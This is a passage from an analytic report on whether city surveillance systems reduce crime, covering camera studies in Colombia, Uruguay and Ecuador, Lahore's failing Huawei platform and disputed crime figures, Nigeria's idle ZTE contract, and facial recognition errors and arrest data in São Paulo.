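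The researchers divided the area around the 587 sites into 22,571 squares of 70 by 70 metres and followed each from January 2012 to July 2015. They counted squares within 120 metres of a working camera as covered, since operators could see clearly up to that distance. They used squares between 120 and 300 metres away to check whether crime had moved there, and those farther away as the comparison group.

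Reported crime in the covered squares fell by 0.0114 offences per square per month, or 19%. Property crime fell by 17% and violent crime by 26%. Reported crime fell by 26% within 60 metres of a camera and by 14% between 60 and 120 metres, which fits an effect of the cameras better than a wider change in policing. When the researchers reassigned the camera locations at random 100 times, the estimate for the actual locations lay at the extreme edge of the results.

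Only about three-quarters of the reported crimes had addresses precise enough to map. But the number of mapped crimes closely tracked the total in each district and month, so the missing quarter probably did not bias the estimate much.

### Deterrence or capture

Cameras could reduce crime by deterring potential offenders who see them, or by helping operators spot robberies so that patrols arrest the robbers and fewer remain on the streets. If cameras worked the second way, arrests near them should rise. In Medellín, arrests did not change measurably in the covered area as a whole, and they fell by 11% within 60 metres of a camera. If the police were not arresting more offenders there, some offenders must have stopped coming.

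The arrest figures are weaker evidence than summaries of the study suggest. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín* reports the 11% fall in arrests without noting that it applies only within 60 metres of a camera. Between 120 and 240 metres away, arrests rose by 7 to 8%. That ring contains many more squares than the area next to the camera, so total arrests in the neighbourhood may have gone up slightly. Some of the arrests in the ring could be of people police caught leaving the monitored streets.

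Evidence from the control room is stronger. Twelve operators worked each shift both before and after the new cameras arrived, so the number of cameras per operator rose from about 32 to 69. The chance that somebody was watching the right screen during a robbery fell by more than half, yet crime near the cameras kept falling relative to other areas. Gómez and colleagues add that two years was too short for recordings to lead to many convictions. The cameras apparently deterred offenders, who could not tell how many people were watching.

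Montevideo's results are also consistent with deterrence, because crime fell within a month of installation, before arrests could have removed many offenders. But Munyo and Rossi had no data on arrests, and some offenders were caught. They cite a newspaper report that courts had used camera images in 288 prosecutions by early 2016. Ventas de Seguridad's *Video surveillance increased security in Uruguay* quotes a police official who counted 96 defendants in the old town in the first year and 144 in the first half of 2015.

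It is unclear how closely anyone watched the screens there. Munyo and Rossi describe a centre with more than a hundred employees, but The Standard CIO reports 16 operators working in four shifts, which would leave about four people per shift to watch 900 cameras.

### Later studies in Bogotá and Ecuador

*Evaluación del Sistema de videovigilancia de Bogotá D.C* (2019), by the city government's Oficina de Análisis de Información y Estudios Estratégicos, evaluates about 2,380 cameras that the city installed between January 2017 and March 2019. Its method closely follows that of the Medellín study. Crime within 120 metres of a camera fell by only 4%, mostly because of fewer thefts. The city had no obvious reason to understate the benefit of its own cameras.

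Bogotá's cameras also stood in places with roughly as much crime as Medellín's, so a lack of crime to prevent does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Bogotá chose sites not only for crime but also for coverage, emergencies and residents' requests. The evaluation also includes an experiment in which the city put up signs announcing the cameras at randomly chosen sites. The signs had no detectable effect. They should have helped if deterrence depends on people knowing about the cameras, but the evaluators warn that the observation period was short.

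*Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) covers all of Ecuador rather than a single city. The draft comes closest to a controlled test of a Chinese platform, because CEIEC was the main contractor for the country's emergency network. The network had 4,730 cameras by August 2019, a few of them with facial recognition. The researchers divided the country's camera areas into 100-by-100-metre squares and compared crime at various distances from each camera with crime more than 500 metres away.

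In squares that contained a camera, reported property crime fell by 33%. The reduction shrank with distance and was close to zero at 200 to 300 metres, the limit of the cameras' range. Beyond that, crime rose by 10% at 300 to 400 metres and by 31% at 400 to 500 metres. These increases were from low numbers, so total crime within 500 metres still fell by 12.6%, or about 490 offences a month nationally.

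The size of the effect is uncertain. Emergency calls about property crime, which do not depend on a victim filing a police report, fell by only 9% in the squares with cameras. The researchers think cameras encourage people to call and that the recorded location of a call is often imprecise, which could make the fall look smaller than it was. Crime fell by 8% around cameras that had no others within 500 metres, compared with 20% around all cameras.

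The estimated fall in crime also grows, reaching 130% in the seventh year. Crime cannot fall by more than 100% from its starting level, so this figure makes sense only if crime on those squares would otherwise have risen steeply. The researchers infer such a rise from squares far from any camera, many of which had little crime to begin with. As in Montevideo, the estimate is smaller when the comparison area is more similar.

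### Where the crime went

Of the four cases, researchers found crime moving to nearby streets only in Ecuador. Munyo and Rossi and the Bogotá evaluators found no displacement. In Medellín, the estimated fall in crime in squares 120 to 300 metres from a camera was very small and could easily be chance. When the researchers split that ring into narrower bands, property crime fell by 7% and violent crime rose by 11% at 180 to 240 metres, but they saw no consistent pattern.

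A small amount of displacement is hard to detect because the displaced crimes spread over a much larger area. The study's figures imply that a single isolated camera in Medellín reduced crime by about 0.1 offences a month across the nine or so squares it covered. In the surrounding ring of about 48 squares, crime could have risen by up to about 0.07 offences a month, the upper limit of the 95% margin of error. It is therefore unlikely that all the prevented crime moved into the ring, but half of it could have.

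Crime could also have moved beyond the area tested for displacement. The rises in Ecuador began 300 metres from a camera, and the Medellín study used squares at that distance as its comparison group. If thieves in Medellín had moved that far, the study would have missed the displacement and overstated the benefit. But Ecuador's cameras cover up to 300 metres and Medellín's only about 120, so thieves in Medellín would not have had to go as far to get out of sight.

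### What a camera prevents for its price

Each camera in Medellín prevented about 0.1 reported crimes a month, or a little over one a year. Each cost about US$10,000, which over five years comes to roughly US$1,600 per crime prevented, excluding operators' wages and repairs.

Gómez and colleagues compared the cameras with a later experiment in which Medellín's police spent more time at crime hot spots. They calculated that US$10,000 spent on a camera would prevent 0.68 crimes over five years, while the same amount spent on patrols would prevent 0.74 over about four and a half years. The camera figure counts crimes prevented in only one 70-metre square per camera, though their estimated effect applies to every square within 120 metres. Counting all nine squares raises it to about six crimes. They also estimated that the programme prevented 67 crimes a month, which is too high, because 448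 cameras preventing about 0.1 crimes a month each would prevent about 47. The higher estimate probably includes squares near the older cameras.

Munyo and Rossi estimated that the cameras in Montevideo cost only US$830 per offence prevented, based on an official total of US$350,000 for cameras, software and police staff. The real cost must have been much higher, because that total is only about US$400 for each of the 850 cameras and would not have paid a hundred employees for long.

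### Whether the results carry over

Bogotá and Medellín have the same national police force, the same laws and similar cameras, but the estimated fall in crime was 4% in Bogotá and 19% in Medellín. A government elsewhere therefore has little reason to expect a 19% fall, even if its police are as good as Medellín's.

The cities with better results had fairly strong police forces. Montevideo's police said their patrols took about five minutes to respond to the control room. Medellín had about 350 officers per 100,000 people, similar to many American cities of its size. The finding that deterrence did not depend on close monitoring is encouraging for places with few operators, but potential offenders in Medellín still had reason to expect that a patrol might come. Where patrols have no fuel, offenders may learn that none will come. The Medellín study followed the covered squares for only about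 ten months on average after installation, which may be too short to show such a change.

Ecuador offers some grounds for optimism, because crime there fell most in poor, crowded, high-crime places, and many of the cities that buy these platforms fit that description. However, the researchers measured the falls in numbers of crimes, so they would tend to be larger wherever there was more crime to prevent. The net reduction was modest in the two largest cities, about 5% in Guayaquil and 10% in Quito.

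Maintenance is a larger obstacle. The Medellín estimate assumes that cameras kept working after they were installed, and Uruguay has paid to keep its system working. A contract published by the Presidencia de Uruguay, the president's office, provides a monthly fee for support and another, more than a third of the total, for replacing vandalised, broken or obsolete cameras. The interior ministry renewed its maintenance services in 2019 and described the purchase as essential (Ministerio del Interior 2019). It has also leased more cameras from SONDA, with an option to buy, under a contract that makes the company responsible for delivering a working system.

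In central Nairobi only about a fifth of the cameras were working, according to evidence at the Masai inquest. If the benefit were proportional to the number of working cameras, a 19% fall would shrink to about 4% there. Cameras that don't work may still deter some people, so the fall could be larger than that, but no study has measured it.

Poor records would make the effect hard both to achieve and to measure. All four studies depended on police or emergency services that recorded the place and date of each incident, and on officials who gave researchers the data. Lahore is closer to the usual case, because its published crime figures have no comparison area. None of the four studies measured what facial recognition adds to an ordinary camera, so it would need its own test, such as the separate evaluation in São Paulo.

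## Lahore's street crime figures and failed cameras

Lahore's Huawei platform opened in January 2018, and the police have street crime figures for the city going back to 2014. Nobody has compared Lahore's streets with and without cameras, as researchers did in Montevideo and Medellín. Critics and supporters of the platform instead cite citywide totals, which depend heavily on how willing police stations are to register complaints.

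### The network and the dispute with Huawei

Feroze (2024), in *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi*, puts the platform's cost at US$150 million. Feroze, a Pakistani civil servant, obtained data from the police and from the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, the provincial body that runs the platform. The platform has 8,000 cameras, of which 1,200 read number plates and 600 recognise faces and check them against police criminal records. The engineering firm Arup, which advised on the project, says 400 staff monitor the cameras. Even if all 400 were on duty at once, each would have 20 cameras to watch.

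The authority aimed to cut police response times from 20 minutes to between seven and nine. It also planned to use software that predicts where crime will happen, but Feroze found that it had not introduced any.

On 1 June 2024, only 5,259 of the 8,000 cameras were working. About 3,000 had gone offline after problems with Huawei over maintenance and replacement, and the authority was replacing them under a new arrangement. The number working also changed from day to day with power cuts, construction and the weather. Ahmed had found nearly half the cameras out of action in 2020, also because of Huawei.

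Neither account gives the terms of the dispute or shows who was at fault. Feroze explains that it did so much damage because the authority depended on Huawei to maintain both hardware and software, and had few people of its own who could do the work. The authority's yearly budget was 3.67 billion rupees, of which 782 million (about US$2.8 million at the 2024 exchange rate) was for maintenance. This maintenance budget was 2% of the platform's purchase price.

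### Why investigators seldom asked for footage

The authority supplies video only when an investigator asks for it. Feroze counted the robbery and snatching cases in which it had done so, and compared them with all registered street crime. His figures for Lahore and for Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, are:

| Year | Street crime, Lahore | Lahore cases with evidence from the platform | Share | Street crime, Karachi |
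|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,687 | – | – | 23,160 |
| 2015 | 3,908 | – | – | 23,876 |
| 2016 | 4,043 | – | – | 18,502 |
| 2017 | 2,768 | – | – | 17,399 |
| 2018 | 3,577 | 455 | 12.7% | 17,421 |
| 2019 | 4,220 | 575 | 13.6% | 21,258 |
| 2020 | 4,038 | 557 | 13.8% | 23,804 |
| 2021 | 14,751 | 884 | 6.0% | 29,173 |
| 2022 | 23,762 | 2,097 | 8.8% | 33,503 |
| 2023 | 35,573 | 2,596 | 7.3% | 35,689 |

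The number of cases with evidence rose almost sixfold between 2018 and 2023. Their share of registered cases fell because registered crime rose tenfold, and much of that increase came from a change in registration. Feroze's conclusion that the police were using the platform less and less therefore does not follow from the falling share. But the share was low in every year, and the figures do not show how many of the cases with evidence led to an arrest or conviction.

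To find out why investigators did not ask more often, Feroze surveyed 100 of them, drawn from all 84 of the city's police stations. Their answers were:

- too much work, 42%
- cumbersome procedures at the authority, 28%
- cameras that did not work, 13%
- crimes outside the area the cameras covered, 9%
- other reasons, 8%

Police figures support officers who blame their workload, though those officers have an interest in doing so. Lahore registered 365,330 cases of all kinds in 2023 and had 2,134 investigators, or about 171 cases for each investigator. That left about two days per case, although the law allows 14. Official standards set a yearly maximum per investigator of 20 serious cases such as murders, 40 ordinary cases, or 70 cases under local and special laws.

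An officer who wanted footage had to travel to the authority's headquarters, hand in his phone at reception and submit a copy of the first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal case. Staff then searched for the video and gave him a CD of anything they found. The authority would not send footage by email or WhatsApp. It said the procedure protected the evidence for court, which is a real concern, but few officers with 170 other cases would spend half a day requesting footage of a phone theft.

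Officers were complaining about this within 15 months of the opening. In *Are safe city authorities actually making Lahore safe?* (Sheikh 2019), they said they could get video from private cameras more easily than from their own colleagues. The article is openly hostile to the authority, but the officers' complaint matches what Feroze found five years later.

Sheikh also describes a far more serious failure, the Sahiwal incident, in which counter-terrorism police stopped a car that the authority had flagged and killed four people in it, including a teenage girl. Even accurate camera tracking can contribute to such deaths if the car was wrongly flagged or the officers who stop it shoot first.

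### Why registered crime rose tenfold

One of Feroze's key findings is that street crime in Lahore did not fall after the platform opened. That is true of registered crime, but the tenfold rise does not show that the cameras failed to deter anyone. Lahore registered an average of 3,945 street crimes a year from 2018 to 2020, when the platform was new, close to the 2014 to 2016 average of 3,879. The total then rose by 265% in 2021.

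*Lahore police turned down 16,000 legit complaints in 10 months*, published in the Pakistani daily Dawn in November 2021, reported that police had just opened cases on 16,533 complaints that stations had refused to register between January and October. Pakistani police call such refusals "burking". Senior officers judge stations by their crime figures, so a station that turns victims away looks safer. The refused complaints included 2,365 robberies and 4,413 vehicle thefts and snatchings. According to Dawn, the police had not previously hidden vehicle crime on such a scale.

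Registered robberies in Lahore rose from 3,360 in 2020 to 9,308 in 2021, according to Dawn's review of the year. Police attributed the higher totals to a new policy of "free registration", under which stations were supposed to accept every complaint. Inam Ghani, then the provincial police chief, told officers to hand each case to an investigator as soon as they had registered it, according to Punjab Police. If the 2021 figure includes all 2,365 robberies that police had earlier refused to register, that backlog alone accounts for about 40% of the increase.

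Murder figures support this explanation, because murders are less likely than phone thefts to go unrecorded. Lahore had 427 murders in 2020 and 432 in 2021. Killings during robberies rose from 25 to 30. If robberies had really almost tripled, robbers would probably have killed many more than five extra people.

Some of the rise was probably real. Dawn reported that social scientists blamed inflation and unemployment, and Karachi's street crime rose by 23% in the same year. Rawalpindi has the same provincial police as Lahore but had no comparable platform. Its registered property crime rose by 25.8% in 2021, while murders fell from 258 to 236. Dawn reported that the city's police chief also attributed the increase to free registration.

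The camera failures of 2020 cannot explain Lahore's jump either. Even if the cameras had been preventing 19% of street crime across the whole city, losing all of them would have raised crime by about 23%, less than a tenth of the actual increase. The 19% assumption is generous, since the Medellín estimate applies only to areas near a camera.

Later comparisons have the same weakness. Dawn's *Lahore police grappling with surge in crimes* (2022) found that registered cases rose 184% between the first eight months of 2021 and the same months of 2022, but stations were turning people away during the earlier period. Police across Punjab later opened another 137,000 cases from old complaints, according to The Express Tribune.

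### Karachi as a comparison

Feroze compared Lahore with Karachi, which had no safe city platform, in what he calls an interrupted time series analysis. This method projects the trend from before an event and checks whether later figures depart from it. He used yearly totals, which gave him only four data points before the opening, and assumed that nothing else had changed.

Karachi is a poor comparison. It is in another province, Sindh, with its own police force, so Punjab's change in registration did not apply there. It also already had 2,077 cameras at 504 sites, in place since 2012, along with some number plate and facial recognition. At best, the comparison would measure what an integrated platform adds to a basic camera network.

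Only the years before the registration change are worth comparing. Registered street crime fell by a quarter in both cities between 2014 and 2017. From 2018 to 2020, its average was about 10% higher than the 2014 to 2017 average in Lahore and hardly different in Karachi. These figures show no sign that the platform reduced crime. But the totals in each city often moved by 20 or 30% from one year to the next, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily have other causes. A fall of a fifth near the cameras might also not show up in these figures, because they cover the whole city, including new districts that have no cameras.

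### Figures that would be more reliable

Murders are the hardest crimes for a police station to hide, but street cameras can do little about most of them. Emergency calls, which the researchers in Ecuador used as a check, would be more useful. An analyst in Lahore would first have to remove the hoaxes, which the authority told Sheikh made up 245,564 of 336,034 calls to the police helpline, or 73%.

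A yearly survey could avoid police records by asking a random sample of residents whether they had been robbed and whether they had reported it. This would also show how much of the rise since 2021 came from police registering a larger share of crimes. In *Safe City Authority Role in the Prevention and Detection of Crime*, Ullah (2023) questioned officers and civilians in Lahore and found that the platform had little effect on crime. But the thesis used a convenience sample, so the answers may not represent the city.

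The maintenance dispute could provide a test of the cameras' effect on crime. If the authority logged when each camera failed, researchers could compare monthly emergency calls near cameras that failed with calls near those that kept working. The comparison would be fair only if the failures were unrelated to crime, so researchers would have to leave out cameras that thieves or vandals broke.

### The claimed 74% fall

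In March 2026 the authority announced that its cameras and AI-based surveillance had helped reduce crime in Lahore by about 74%. *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc* (2026), from Pakistan's state news agency APP, gives the underlying figures as 4,272 cases in January 2025 and 1,108 in February 2026.

This before-and-after comparison sets January against February, which is three days shorter, so the daily fall was 71%. A comparison with February 2025 would have been better. It is also unclear which offences were counted. The authority's spokesperson mentioned robbery, theft, snatching and other property crime, but *Lahore Crime Falls Sharply But Police Figures Tell Different Stories* (Ahmad, 2026) cites police records of 39,624 thefts in the first eight months of 2026. That is almost 5,000 a month, more than four times the authority's total for February, so the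 authority's figure must exclude most thefts.

Ahmad, who writes for The Lahore Times, collected the other claims that officials made in late 2026:

| Date | Who made the claim | Claimed fall |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | City police chief | "Heinous" crime 47%, robbery 44% |
| 10 November | Head of police operations | Property crime 73%, robbery 95% |
| 19 November | Police spokesperson | Serious crime 45%, robbery 47% |
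| 23 November | City police chief | Robbery, car theft and car snatching together 68% |

The announcements rarely gave the baseline or the list of offences, so nobody outside the police can reconcile a 44% fall in robbery with a 95% fall. Ahmad cites police data in which registered dacoity, or robbery by a gang, rose by 20% in the wider Lahore region but fell by 72% across Punjab.

Police may also be refusing complaints again. *Delays and denials*, in The News, reports that lawyers and residents still find it hard to get a case registered, although the city's police chief, Bilal Siddique Kamyana, says he opposes withholding registration to make crime look lower. *Lahore Crime Down 47%, CCPO Says, but Abduction Reports Keep Rising* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that murder fell by only 9%, which is consistent with some under-registration. But most murders are not robberies, so murder could stay level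 even if robbery really fell.

Killings during robberies are a better check on the robbery figures. Punjab Police's *Punjab Records Historic Reduction in Heinous and Property Crimes in 2025* (2026) reports that they fell by 73% across the province in 2025, close to the 71% fall in robbery and dacoity combined. In 2021 the two had moved very differently in Lahore. Unless the police also began classifying these killings differently, much of the recent fall in robbery is probably real.

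It is unclear how much the cameras contributed to the fall in crime. Robbery fell across the province by close to the 74% the authority claims for Lahore, although Lahore had the oldest and most developed platform in Punjab. The authority credited a joint strategy with the police and the Crime Control Department (CCD), a provincial force the government set up in early 2025 to pursue hardened criminals.

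The CCD has killed hundreds of suspects in armed clashes, known locally as "encounters". *The CCD's role in Punjab* (2026), a fact-finding report by the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, reports 670 encounters between 15 April and 15 December 2025, in which 924 suspects and two police officers died. By June 2026 the count had reached 808 encounters and at least 1,100 dead suspects, according to IANS's *Rights body flags massive surge in killings by Pakistani authorities in Punjab* (2026).

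HRCP concluded that the CCD had a deliberate policy of staging encounters, and called for a judicial inquiry. In nearly every official account it reviewed, the suspects fired first. The commission's death totals come from press reports and cover the whole province, so they do not show how many people died in Lahore. The CCD denies the allegations and cites the fall in crime as proof that its methods work.

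The authority and the CCD both take credit for the same fall, but the CCD has the stronger case on timing. By the authority's own figures, crime rose from 4,272 cases in January 2025 to 4,522 in March, when the platform was already seven years old. The CCD began operations in April, and by December the monthly total was 1,264. The authority had also been replacing thousands of broken cameras, so the platform may have contributed. But a government that bought the same cameras hoping for a 74% fall would be copying only part of what Lahore did, and perhaps the less important part.

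It will soon be even harder to separate the two. By August 2026 the camera system had reached every district in Punjab, according to The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026). The government planned to expand it in phases, starting with 18 districts and using software written in the province. Researchers could still use the staggered opening dates, as the Montevideo study did, if they can also obtain the dates and locations of the CCD's operations.

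### What Nigeria's US$470 million bought

Lahore's network lost at least a third of its cameras but kept running. In Nigeria, a police system with cameras in the capital, Abuja, and the largest city, Lagos, appears to have largely stood idle since it was installed more than a decade ago.

Nigeria's government signed the US$470 million contract with ZTE on 7 August 2010. That December, China Eximbank lent it US$399.5 million, 85% of the price, over 20 years at 2.5% interest, according to *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*, an entry in AidData, an American database of Chinese lending. Nigeria paid the remaining US$70.5 million itself. The finance ministry has confirmed both sums and says the loan money arrived between 2011 and 2013, according to Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract*.

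The cameras were a small part of the purchase. AidData lists five components:

- a national radio and telephone network for the security services, with 675 base stations and room for 1.5 million subscriber lines
- about 2,000 solar-powered cameras, divided between Abuja and Lagos
- video conferencing for police commands
- databases for the police
- an emergency call system

According to Nigeria Communications Week, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the 1.5 million phone lines were meant to earn revenue.

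*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, the March 2026 Institute of Development Studies report behind the continent-wide spending totals, describes what seems to be the same money very differently. According to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*, the report says that Nigeria spent more than US$470 million on AI-enabled facial recognition and number plate recognition. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, links that sum to a ZTE and Hikvision police project that included video conferencing and cameras in Lagos and Abuja. That project closely matches the 2010 contract.

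AidData's list of what ZTE supplied includes neither facial recognition nor plate reading. The ITWeb Africa article also mentions about 10,000 smart cameras in Nigerian cities, five times as many as ZTE installed, so some must come from other projects. But if the US$470 million is mainly the 2010 contract, more than a fifth of the US$2.1 billion that eleven African countries reportedly spent on AI surveillance paid for what was mostly a phone network. Continuing crime in Abuja is also not evidence that AI surveillance does not work, because the city never had a working version of it.

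According to several accounts, the cameras were of little or no use. Morris (2016), in *China's ZTE Under Investigation in Nigerian Security Network Failure*, described the system as incomplete and "effectively mothballed", with exploding batteries and cameras that recorded nothing. Reporters from ICIR, a Nigerian investigative newsroom, inspected sites around Abuja and found that vandals had stripped cameras, cables, batteries and solar panels. They wrote that the cameras had never worked. AidData records the project as completed, but says the network then lay idle for years because it cost too much to run.

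Nigerian officials have disagreed about who was to blame. At hearings in 2016, some witnesses blamed poor work by ZTE, and others blamed the government's refusal to pay for upkeep. The government had awarded the contract without competitive bidding, and the agreement reportedly barred public discussion of many of its terms. ZTE's managing director in Nigeria welcomed the inquiry and said the company would "come out clean", according to News Express' *$470 million CCTV Camera Project* (2016).

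President Muhammadu Buhari announced in June 2020 that his government had revived the system, but Tribune Online's *Chinese loans* described it as still abandoned. In October 2025 the House of Representatives opened another investigation, after a member complained that Nigeria was paying for a contract that had produced nothing usable.

The campaign group SERAP won a court order in 2023 requiring the finance ministry to disclose where the money went. The ministry eventually released an inventory listing 61,970 of an expected 68,005 items as delivered. Even if the rest never arrived, Nigeria received about 91% of the equipment, so missing deliveries alone do not explain why the system failed. The ministry says it has no detailed records of which local subcontractors received payments.

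The House was still investigating on 10 November 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme*). Nigeria had paid China Eximbank US$89 million in interest and US$92 million of the principal by the end of 2020, and its repayments run until 2030.

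## Facial recognition in Salvador and São Paulo

Unlike the ordinary cameras studied in Montevideo and Medellín, facial recognition can pick out someone with a years-old arrest warrant, even if they are doing nothing suspicious. Brazilian governments have adopted it widely, and São Paulo publishes enough figures to show who gets arrested and how often the system is wrong.

### Salvador's system and its spread across Brazil

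Salvador, the capital of the north-eastern state of Bahia, began with a pilot from Huawei and the Spanish company Iecisa. A contract worth about R$665 million then extended the system to 77 other cities. In an early success, the system helped police arrest a wanted man in disguise at Salvador's 2019 Carnival. A December 2025 opinion from São Paulo's state assembly quotes a bill's sponsor citing that arrest as an example of the technology's effectiveness (Alesp, 2025).

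The arrest shows that the software can find a face in a crowd, but it does not show that Salvador became safer. Salvador had the system before the other 77 cities, so researchers could use the staggered opening dates, as in Punjab, to test whether the system made the city safer.

One man spent 26 days in custody after a false match. A fingerprint check can expose such an error within hours, so police and courts are also to blame. In the neighbouring state of Sergipe, military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, from the stands of a stadium during a football final in April 2024. His case is the best known of 24 failures that CESeC, a Rio de Janeiro centre that studies public security, found between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). São Paulo's own reports list 59 such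 errors in a single year, so the true number is far higher.

CESeC also keeps the main count of Brazilian facial recognition projects, through a monitor called O Panóptico. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gave an early total of at least 195, with projects in every state. CESeC and the federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) counted 337 active projects in *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), which traces the expansion to 2014 and its consolidation to a 2019 federal ordinance. The newest count, from September 2025, is 442 projects, reported in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation by CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes. An estimated 87 million people, about two in five Brazilians, live where these projects operate, though many of them may never pass a camera.

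CESeC found 509 arrests made with facial recognition between 2019 and 2022, and Nunes told Rápido no Ar that the real number was much larger. More than 90% of the 184 people whose arrests CESeC identified in 2019 were Black. That figure covers all arrests, including correct ones, so it does not show that the software made more mistakes with Black faces. It could also result from whose names were on the watchlists and where the cameras were.

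### Who supplied São Paulo's system

São Paulo's system, Smart Sampa, is the largest in Latin America. In May 2023 the city selected a bid of R$9.2 million a month, or R$552 million (about US$115 million) over five years, for an initial 20,000 cameras. Biometric Update's *$1.9M a month bid wins contract for São Paulo 20K camera biometric* attributes the bid to PK9, a Brazilian consultancy. The city signed the contract that August with the Smart City SP consortium, according to the city council's *Justificativa* (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2025).

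According to PRODAM, the city's own technology company, the consortium had to run the software platform and supply the equipment. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Termo de Referência Smart Sampa* also required the contractor to obtain every licence the service needed. It is not established who made the cameras or the face-matching software. Ramiro and Cruz (2023) found in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance* that Brazilian cities commonly leave facial recognition to private companies, often with little transparency.

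Smart Sampa should therefore not be counted as an imported safe city platform. Some of its parts are probably foreign, because Hikvision and Dahua hold so much of the world's camera market, but the city hired a local consortium and pays it a monthly fee. PRODAM now offers the system to other Brazilian cities in its *Ficha de produto Smart Sampa*. The system is a useful comparison for Salvador because any city that matches faces against a list of wanted people has to deal with false alerts.

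### What the arrest figures contain

When a face on camera closely resembles one on the watchlist, a municipal guard operator compares the two images, watches the video, checks that the arrest warrant is still active and then sends a patrol. If the officers confirm the match, or cannot rule it out, they take the person to a police station, where police verify the person's identity, for example with fingerprints.

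The city began matching faces against its list of wanted people on 21 November 2024. It published the results for the first six months in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* and for the next six in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*:

| Outcome | November 2024 to May 2025 | May to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped after a face alert | 1,246 | 1,334 |
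| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released in the street | 11 | 7 |
| Released at the station, warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| Released at the station, faulty record | 6 | 5 |
| Released at the station, wrong or doubtful face match | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, 91% of the people stopped were wanted on a valid warrant. About 8% went to a police station and were then released. In most of those cases, the software had identified the right person, but a court had since cancelled the warrant or acquitted them and nobody had updated the national database. The city blames the courts for these errors, with some justification, but it knows the database is unreliable and still uses it to send out patrols.

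The city states that nobody was arrested because of a face-matching error, but it does not count people as arrested if the police took them to a station and then released them. *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, an AFP report published by eNCA, says that an 80-year-old retiree was held for hours after the system confused him with a rapist. In another case, armed police handcuffed a patient during therapy at a mental health centre, and the authorities later said that his warrant was no longer valid. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake". The city's figures would not include a mistake that the police station also failed to notice, which is presumably how a man can spend 26 days in custody.

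The figures also cannot show whether the software makes more mistakes with Black people. Race is missing for about half of those arrested in the second period and for 27 of the 36 people wrongly or doubtfully matched. Even a complete table would not answer the question, because the city says it takes race from the arrest warrant, which in a false match describes the wanted person rather than the person stopped.

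### How 500,000 faces produce 50 wrong alerts

Suppose, for illustration, that a city's cameras scan 500,000 faces a day and that 100 of them belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and makes one false match for every 10,000 other faces. The day's alerts would be:

- Right: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Wrong: 499,900 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 50

About 64% of the 140 alerts would be correct, even though the software wrongly flags only one innocent face in 10,000. If only ten wanted people passed the cameras, the software would produce nine correct alerts and still about 50 false ones, so 15% would be correct. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which the supplier cannot control.

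A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. São Paulo's grew from about 80,000 faces in the first period to 172,000 in the second, and the same growth in this example would raise the 50 wrong alerts to about 108, more than half of the total. With 172,000 names, one false match per 10,000 faces scanned is already a demanding standard, because it allows only one error in 1.7 billion comparisons.

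São Paulo's results show a similar effect. In early February 2025 the city raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 90% to 92%. (A score of 92% does not mean a 92% chance that the two images show the same person.) Of the first period's 23 wrong or doubtful matches, 17 came before the change and six after it, a fall from about 1.6 a week to 0.4. In the second period the rate rose back to about 1.4 a week. The city government attributes the second-period cases partly to the longer watchlist and the additional cameras.

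The city also seems to have applied the new threshold inconsistently. The operating procedure attached to its first report, which it approved in May 2025, still set operators' threshold for action at 90% for wanted people and 80% for missing people.

Fifty wrong alerts a day would come to more than 9,000 in six months, yet guards in São Paulo took only 36 people to a station because of a wrong or doubtful match in that time. The system may be more accurate than the one in the example, or operators may have rejected nearly all the wrong alerts without sending guards. The city's figures cover only people whom guards stopped, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If operators are rejecting most of the wrong alerts, a city that used the same software with fewer or less careful operators would have many more wrongful stops.

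### The case for Smart Sampa

The system catches some dangerous people, which is the strongest argument for it. In the second six months, the people arrested on warrants included 38 wanted for homicide, 20 for killings during robberies and 28 for rape, including the rape of children and others legally unable to consent. Some might have stayed free for years. The system also located 102 missing people over the year. Of the 63 found in the second six months, 40 went to a police station to close their case instead of returning to their families, some because they did not want to go back.

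Other benefits do not depend on facial recognition. Number plate recognition helped the police seize 703 vehicles and arrest 196 people in the second period. In the first period, the city provided images or data for 275 of the 432 requests from state police investigators, a much better service than investigators in Lahore received. AFP reports that the system had also helped catch nearly 4,000 people committing crimes, which an ordinary camera and an alert operator could do.

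Officials also credit the system with reducing crime. Robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, according to the city. ABCD Jornal (2025) reports a larger fall of about 31% in the city centre, from 1,736 robberies in February 2024 to 1,205 in February 2025. This before-and-after comparison is unusually favourable to the system because Carnival, which fills the centre with crowds and phone thieves, was in February in 2024 but in early March in 2025. The newspaper also credits more officers, new equipment and cooperation with the state government.

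The city prefers to measure results by the number of arrests, and it has installed an LED panel, the "Prisômetro", in front of the monitoring centre to show a running total. Alan Fernandes of the Brazilian Forum on Public Security, a research organisation, told Brasil de Fato that the panel was political marketing and had no effect on security. The city said the panel was meant to provide transparency.

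### The evaluation that found no effect

In "Smart Sampa watches, but does not protect" (title translated; CESeC, 2025), Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes examined whether crime changed more in São Paulo than elsewhere. Law student Breno de Carvalho Monteiro describes their methods and results in *Internet*, a volume of conference papers edited by Pinto, Guerra and colleagues (2025).

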